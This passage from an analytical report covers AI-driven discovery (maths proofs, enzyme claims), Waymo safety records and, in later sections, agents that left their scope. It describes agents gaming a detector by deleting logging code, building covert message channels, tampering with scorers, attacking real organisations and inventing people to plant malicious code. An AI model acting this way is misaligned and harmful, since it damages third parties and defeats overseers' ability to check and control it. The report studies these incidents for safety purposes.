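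The older systems count against the general claim. POET stopped producing new courses because it ran out of variations on its five kinds of setting. It continued for much longer when it had a richer way to describe terrain, with the same scoring for crossing it. AdA needed more varied tasks and a larger network. Voyager found far fewer items when it used a weaker language model with the same critic.

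People can also narrow a search without changing the scorer. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for programs that imitate players in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Every program had to take the same inputs, return the same kinds of output and use at most ten adjustable numbers. The search could not have found a more accurate program that needed eleven, even with a better scorer.

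The scorer is therefore plausibly the main limit on program search in mathematics and computing, where the representation is already expressive and the models are strong. For open-ended systems in general, the limit is whichever fixed part first stops the system from producing new things.

### When the system writes its own tasks or scores

Letting a system write its own tasks has worked well where feedback from the environment could rule out bad ones. Voyager's curriculum sometimes included making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game at the time. The attempt failed with an error message, and Voyager wasted some effort on a few more tries before moving on.

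Mistakes in scoring are more serious because they can enter the archive. Voyager's critic once failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Such an error throws away a good program, but Voyager may write it again later. Wrongly approving a bad program would be worse, because new skills could rely on it. If one in 20 programs in the library were faulty and a new skill used ten programs from the library, the chance that all ten worked would be about 60% (0.95^10). Still, Voyager did much better with its imperfect critic than with none.

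A system built to improve its score may also change how that score is measured. In a separate experiment, the DGM's developers tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. They scored each agent with a detector that looked for special markers in its logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, but it still invented results. The developers noticed because they read the agent's code, which would be much harder with thousands of agents.

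When a score for novelty or interest is wrong, no error message reveals it. Hughes and colleagues suggest using a language model inside the system to steer it towards what people would find interesting, and several systems already choose tasks this way. If the model that proposes ideas and the model that judges them have learned from similar text, the judge may reward familiar ideas and reject unusual ones that would have led to something new. The evidence that models are similar makes this a reasonable worry, though nobody has shown that the problem has stopped a long run from producing new things.

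Researchers could test whether a system is open-ended by letting it set its own tasks and scores for several months while a panel of people regularly judged a sample of the results. The panel's verdicts would have to stay hidden from the system. The system would pass this test if the panel continued to be surprised and to learn from the results. If its own scores kept rising after the panel had stopped seeing anything new, it would be improving only by its own standard.

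## Case reports of discoveries and research by AI

Until someone runs a test like that, most of the evidence that AI systems can discover things comes from case reports of individual results, often published by the company whose model produced them. To judge such a report, it helps to know who chose the problem, who judged the result, how many attempts failed, and whether anyone independent has confirmed it.

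### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics offers the clearest cases because a computer can check a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a small trusted program can verify step by step. The program checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, some of which became central to their fields while others were almost forgotten. AI systems had solved a number of Erdős's problems by the summer of 2026. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and Thomas Bloom, who runs an online catalogue of the problems, write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the solved ones were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Bloom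 therefore picked 68 open problems that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had a command line, mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human help. To succeed, it had to submit a Lean proof or disproof of the conjecture. A separate program checked that the submission proved or disproved the original statement without extra assumptions.

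A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied settings, and it solved three more problems.

| Problem | What Astra proved | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums can fit into a smaller range than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
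| **74** | A network needs at most three colours if all its finite parts are close enough to being two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| **126** | The sums of pairs from n numbers have at least about √n different prime factors between them | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| **548** | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| **571** | For any fraction from 1 up to (but not including) 2, the number of links needed to force some pattern grows as that power of the network's size | 1 of 3 | $617 |

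Problem 1 doesn't count towards the score because of a pricing error. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's rates and let Astra spend almost twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded the disproof, which had cost more than $300.

They also reported the failures, which companies seldom do. Apart from the five solved problems, they tried 56 of the others two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. At the benchmark's success rate of 3%, one solution would cost about $10,000.

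That rate may underestimate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, an earlier result by an OpenAI model whose written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library.

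On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. The sample is small, but it is evidence that a model can solve a hard problem in more than one way.

### How the Erdős–Sós proof works

The solution to problem 548 is short enough to show what was new in it. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them, and a tree is a connected graph without cycles. The problem is a 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Vera Sós that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, when n is at least k.

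For a graph with n = 9 points and trees with k = 4 points, (k − 2)n/2 = 9. Three separate triangles have nine edges in total and contain no tree with four points, because each triangle has only three points. The conjecture is that any graph with nine points and ten edges contains both possible four-point trees, a path through four points and a star with three arms.

Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

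1. List the points in some order, v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, and choose a position j such that an edge joins v₁ to vⱼ. If the graph has m edges, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this. Either end of any edge can come first, and the remaining n − 1 points can follow in any order.
2. Choose a tree T with k points and make one of them its root. An argument by induction, which derives each case from smaller ones, shows that the same number is at most C(T) + (k − 2)n!. Here C(T) counts the cases in which the points from v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of T with its root at v₁.
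3. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) = 0, so 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain T.

For ten edges on nine points, the first count gives 2 × 10 × 8! = 806,400. If there were no copy of the tree, the count could be at most 2 × 9! = 725,760, so there must be a copy.

Counting one thing in two ways and arguing by induction are both standard techniques in this field. The new part is the choice of what to count, which makes the induction work. Mathematicians had proved many special cases since 1962 without finding this argument. In Boden's terms, the proof explores an existing style of mathematics without changing its rules, but this is little indication of how hard it was to find. No solution was known, so none was in the training data, and nobody gave Astra a hint.

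Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about judging novelty, because solving even a famous problem may take only a small, overlooked change to existing methods. They point out that experts need time to distinguish a significant new idea from repackaged work.

An earlier episode shows why outside review matters. In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found solutions in published papers that Bloom didn't know about.

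### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem permits.

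OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives this account of the work:

1. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems.
2. They told some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.
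3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and share them.
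5. After about 88 hours, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

In the Navier–Stokes work, people chose the problem and decided which lines of work should get more computing. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges joint work by mathematicians and AI models. The agents wrote 300 billion tokens, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The announcement reports solutions to only two of the problems they tried, and the record of failures is incomplete.

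The approach also came largely from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba. While most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown, Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba constructed an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combined them into a solution whose speed becomes infinite. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the result did not solve the prize problem. The AI system appears to have supplied the missing step, a sequence whose combined force stays smooth.

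That step was hard, and experts had not managed it. But it was Martínez-Zoroa who departed from the usual method, and that departure is closer to what Boden called transforming. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

It is less clear whether the system worked independently of a rival project. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related problems and kept drafts in Codex. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents hadn't seen this work before its release, but at first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said that an internal investigation had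 ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, though this isn't outside confirmation.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the written proof OpenAI released differs from its Lean version. Many readers had assumed that the Lean version confirmed the written proof.

A short exercise shows that Lean can accept an AI's formal version of an argument even when the original argument is wrong. GPT-6 Astra was asked to write a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra returned a Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

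In the Navier–Stokes work, the Lean proof also differs from the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The evidence for the theorem is therefore strong, but mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper still have to check it line by line.

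The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be slow. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

### Claims since October

OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model on 6 October, and larger claims followed. Hindustan Times and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how far outsiders had been able to check those later claims.

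| Claim | Date (2026) | What outsiders can examine | Outside checks by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: 722 manuscripts** | 6 October | The manuscripts, many with Lean proofs | Epoch AI lists solutions to many of Bloom's 68 problems among them |
| **OpenAI: the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis** | 26 October | The model's output | Experts could begin to study it |
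| **OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (half of a Millennium problem)** | 26 October | About a million lines of Lean, but not the 1,147-page written proof | Five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had convened, accepted it on 10 November |
| **Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude: the Riemann hypothesis** | 20 November | A four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean | Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the statement and proof on 21 November |
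| **Buckmaster and Alpöge: a Navier–Stokes breakdown without any outside force** | 20 November | A 79-page paper, without the numerical file for a key step | None possible in full until the file is available |

Most of the 722 manuscripts are less well confirmed than the table's first row might suggest. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The solutions to Bloom's problems are easier to assess, because he had judged the problems important before anyone solved them. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

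The Hindustan Times has published conflicting reports on the Riemann proof. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* says that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement expresses the real problem. But the newspaper's earlier explainer quotes the two organisations' joint certificate, which covers that point, so the earlier account is more convincing.

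The Yang–Mills proof, like the Navier–Stokes one, builds on a programme that a person began. Tadeusz Balaban developed the techniques in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban might have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, and guesses that its solution is a long way off. If an AI solved that half, it would be stronger evidence that AI can find its own approach.

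### Proofs that people have yet to learn from

A proof can be correct without teaching people much. The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills result said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Alpöge directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those steps and that his summary of them might make no sense.

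By Hughes and colleagues' definition, a stream of certified theorems would be open-ended for human mathematicians only if studying the early ones helped them anticipate the later ones. The Erdős–Sós proof looks promising in this respect because a student could follow it and try the same kind of count on another problem. Bloom has also started to digest the disproof of problem 1, which he found more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). But Alpöge himself described the 17 million lines of code as "full of garbage", and nobody can yet digest them.

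The obstacle may be temporary. Alpöge expects most of his argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one, and a model could help find it. Another AI system might also learn directly from the code, and the work could then be open-ended for that observer before it is for any person.

### The enzyme dispute

Laboratory science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so other researchers have to repeat the experiments to confirm a finding. It may be harder to establish where the finding came from than whether it is true.

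On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both claims could be true, since the enzyme system could be real and missing from the published literature even if the crucial idea came from the Copenhagen group. Claude could also have reached the same conclusion from other evidence. To decide between these possibilities, an independent investigator would need dated records of what the group told Claude, what information was available when Claude worked on the problem, and which predictions went beyond the group's results. Repeating the experiments could confirm the enzyme system but couldn't show who discovered it.

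There is no agreement here either on who chose the problem. If the group's findings reached the model and pointed it towards the system, people had already done the work of noticing something worth studying. An unpublished source is harder to rule out than a published one because outsiders can't search for it.

### Research from question to conclusion

Besides solving stated problems, researchers have to decide which experiments would answer a question, notice when a result is misleading, and judge what it supports. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of this process by giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the agents' results and rejected both. A run on one of the papers with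 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

The models completed the engineering but did not produce research that these experts would accept. The experts' verdict is informative because they knew the subject unusually well, but they had already answered the same question and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and both models are older than Astra.

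Mathematicians ran a similar test with better-defined questions. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, organisers gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also considered novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations. The contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' result fits the idea that AI systems do better when someone has stated exactly what needs proving, but the fields, models and judges differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

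AI companies report rapid progress on a much larger sample of research work, their own. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

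In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

These figures are good evidence that the companies now hand much more of their research to AI than they did at the start of the year, but weaker evidence about discovery. If Claude took over a large amount of routine testing, its share of the work would rise even if people still had every important idea. OpenAI's count of completed tasks has the same limitation, because when a task is well defined, a person has already decided what to find out. Outsiders could learn more from a random sample of these projects, including abandoned ones, with a record of who proposed each question and who changed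 direction when something failed.

### From single results to rates

The Erdős–Sós proof refutes the claim that a language model can solve only problems whose solutions already exist in its training data. One confirmed case is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, no matter how many other attempts failed.

The number of failures matters a great deal for estimating how often such results will occur, because a company that solves 10 problems out of 12 can publish the same ten papers as one that solves 10 out of 1,000. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, it put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The benchmark of 68 problems does report the number of failures,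 for one model, one budget and one person's choice of problems.

The successes so far also don't show that any one system would keep making discoveries. The number of solved problems on Bloom's list rose from 5 to 17 in about two months, but different people and models contributed, and OpenAI's new model was more capable than Astra. The list is also fixed, so a system that finished it would have to find new problems worth solving, which Adamczewski and Bloom note is often the harder part of mathematics.

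One small sign of this is a result that Anthropic published before Alpöge's proof. Staff had asked Claude to try to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but the work produced a different result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which nobody had requested. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the result, and a Lean version passed the standard checker. A person had still chosen the subject, and the result was a by-product of one request, not a research programme.

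## Records of deployed systems and of agents that left their scope

Case reports cover results that someone chose to announce. Records of systems in regular use also include failures, and some include how much people used the system, so readers can calculate a failure rate. Driverless taxis have the best records of this kind. For general-purpose agents, the most detailed records are reports on security tests in the summer of 2026 in which agents went beyond their scope, meaning the actions and targets they were allowed.

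### Where a driverless taxi may drive

A driverless taxi is a bounded system. It can do little more than steer, brake, accelerate and signal, and its one job is to reach a destination safely. But nobody can list everything that might happen on a street.

Operators deal with this by restricting the car to an operational design domain, which is the set of places and conditions where it is approved to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. The domain limits what the car is permitted to do, in order to keep it close to situations its developers have prepared it for.

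The domain also separates the top two levels on the standard scale of driving automation. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision inside its domain, while a Level 5 car could drive anywhere. Level 5 cars don't exist yet, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. They drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes.

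### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone seriously injured or killed** | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| **An airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| **Any reported injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

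Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. At the human rate, they would have been in about 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal rules require, and bases the human figures on police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. For the last row, it also raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference would still be about 74%.

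The comparison group includes drunk and tired drivers, so these figures don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. The cities have almost no snow, and the method can't adjust for time of day. The mileage is also too low to compare deaths alone. American drivers have slightly more than one fatality per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance.

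*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the analysis, published in a peer-reviewed journal but still produced by Waymo. The IIHS study is a useful outside check. Its researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial events, and kept crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own estimate. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

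Together, these records are strong evidence that a narrow system can do well in a world nobody can fully describe, as long as people choose its task and keep it within suitable conditions.

### A flooded road and a city without power

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Unlike the weather models trained without examples of strong hurricanes, the car's software registered the unusual condition, but it chose a response that suits many other hazards and is unsafe in a flood.

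Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, adding restrictions for times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, and engineers were still working on a permanent software fix in May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). A major advantage of a system whose permissions are easy to state and enforce is that its operator can keep it out of situations it handles badly before anyone has taught it to do better.

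An earlier failure involved the whole fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a confirmation request before proceeding. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some taxis waited in the road for an answer. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, notes that some taxis were blocking others.

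Because the cars all run the same software, hundreds of them can make the same request at once and cause gridlock, even if the request causes no trouble when one car makes it. Waymo's crash comparison wouldn't detect this failure, since a car that stops and waits may not hit anything.

### Severe harm from a simple classifier

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows that a system with very few possible outputs can contribute to severe harm. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select benefit claims for checking. The model was trained on past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and its only output was a score for each new claim.

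Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used nationality as a risk factor, which raised the scores of non-Dutch applicants. The officials who reviewed high-scoring claims received no explanation of the scores. Small paperwork mistakes often led the authority to demand that families repay everything they had received. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

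The model was only one cause. Fraud investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected their childcare agencies, and for years the courts accepted the authority's strict reading of the repayment rules. Officials turned a score into a demand for tens of thousands of euros, which families had little chance to challenge. So even when a system can take only a fixed set of actions, the institution using it can act on the results in ways those limits don't cover.

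Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, working with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, examined the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted its training data, and the difference largely disappeared. But in a 2023 trial on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating, and the city abandoned it.

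The developers had taken the risk of bias seriously, but their correction for it worked on past records and not on new applicants. Only a live trial revealed this. The city could run the trial because the model had one kind of output, which could be compared with caseworkers' decisions.

### OpenAI's agents and the message board

General-purpose agents are harder to test because testers can't list everything an agent might do. Companies and governments measure agents' hacking skills with exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that block such activity in public products to see what the model can do without them.

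In July 2026, OpenAI was running an exercise called ExploitGym. Each agent was told to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and not to use other methods. The agents weren't supposed to be able to contact one another or the internet, but they could install software from a shared internal store.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was on contract to it from another research group, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and give this account:

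1. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Some had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness couldn't actually be used to get the flag.
2. On 8 July, agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the software store. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag.
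4. They organised large projects to get past this check by replacing the software they were meant to attack, altering their own records or interfering with the scoring.
5. One of these projects led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents were taking part by the afternoon of 11 July.

OpenAI hadn't set up any second check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out.

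Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The later explanation is more convincing because the agents could already work out every flag and had little use for a list of answers. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of those tasks.

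About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators couldn't query the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

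In the prompts, Claude's task was to find a flag in a simulated network without internet access. The prompts set no limits on where it could look. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment.

In the first incident, an invented company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in all four runs. During these runs, it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on.

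In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

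Anthropic concluded that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had mostly done what they were asked, but the prompt had described their situation incorrectly. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This interpretation also suits the company, but Anthropic did report the evidence against it, including Opus 4.7's behaviour.

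### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the behaviour in its own tests on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and most came from a sustained effort by a single agent. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm,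 but said that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

AISI concluded that the agents did these things to solve the challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but nobody had forbidden it either, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need such an instruction.

### A fixed goal and unlisted means

In all three records, people chose the goal and agents pursued it in ways nobody had planned. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior". The agents' basic choices were also fixed, since they could only write text and call tools. People could not tell from either limit beforehand that an agent would recruit other agents or invent a person.

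Using a software store as a message board is also a new use for an object, which Roli and colleagues thought a machine could find only by luck. Luck is a poor explanation here because it happened more than once. Agents had already used the store this way in June. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day, and within about 20 hours the new agents were leaving messages again. The idea may still have come from their training, because writing on computer security often discusses hidden channels. In Boden's terms, the agents got well outside their scope just by combining and exploring.

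The claim that the agents had a fixed objective needs qualifying, because they were guided by their own idea of what would count as success, which came partly from a paper they had read. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, but the agents worked for days to satisfy a stricter scorer they had imagined. Someone who knew exactly how OpenAI calculated the scores would therefore still have failed to predict the attack.

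Individual agents also did things that a wish for a high score doesn't explain. Some joined experiments that could have ruined their own chances but would give the group information. Wijk and colleagues note that agents sometimes did this when they already thought the scorer would disqualify them, so they may have had little to lose. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had worked on something that originated with it. Many of the 700 may therefore have joined the attack because another agent asked them to. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators weren't asked to investigate whether this was the cause.

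The evidence about motives has another weakness. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and was one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents' preoccupation with the scorer is fairly well established, because it also appears in the thousands of messages they sent, but the reasons any particular agent joined in are much less certain.

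The group produced surprising methods for five days, but none of this establishes that it was open-ended, because nobody has measured whether the later methods were still new to an observer who had followed the earlier ones. The message board would be good material for such a test. Security specialists could read different amounts of it and then try to predict the last two days' projects.

### Whether bad test design explains the incidents

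A rival reading puts the blame on the tests. An agent with an impossible task and an unlocked door will try the door, on this view, and the solution is to write better tasks and lock it. All three records give this some support:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits in the instructions** | Use only the specified weakness | None on where to look; the prompt said there was no internet | None on deceiving people or on how to use the internet |
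| **Internet access** | Not intended; agents got around the isolation | Not intended, but open by mistake | Intended, for downloading tools |
| **Could agents solve the task as set?** | Not in an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks | In two of the incidents, agents had trouble reaching the simulated target | Yes, but some prompts wrongly implied that they couldn't |
| **Did agents recognise that they had gone too far?** | Yes, in their written reasoning | In five of six runs they recognised a real target; one stopped | Mixed evidence |

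Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

The rival reading explains Anthropic's second and third incidents fairly well. Given the prompt, the models could reasonably take most of what they encountered as part of the exercise, and the research model stopped when it found out otherwise. The reading is weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognising that the company was real. It is weaker still for OpenAI's agents, because their instructions specified the method and the agents acknowledged that they were breaking the rules.

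AISI's runs come closest to directly testing whether agents leave their scope only because their tasks are impossible. AISI reports that in some runs agents left their scope even with a solvable task and correct instructions. It gives no separate rates for correct and misconfigured prompts, so the misconfigured prompts may still have made the behaviour much more common.

Bad test design explains how the agents could reach real organisations, and probably why so many of them were looking for a way around their tasks, but it doesn't explain what they did with the opportunity. A mistake in the set-up matters far more when the system searches for ways to use it. If a bank left a network connection open on the computer that runs its loan classifier, the classifier would go on approving and declining loans.

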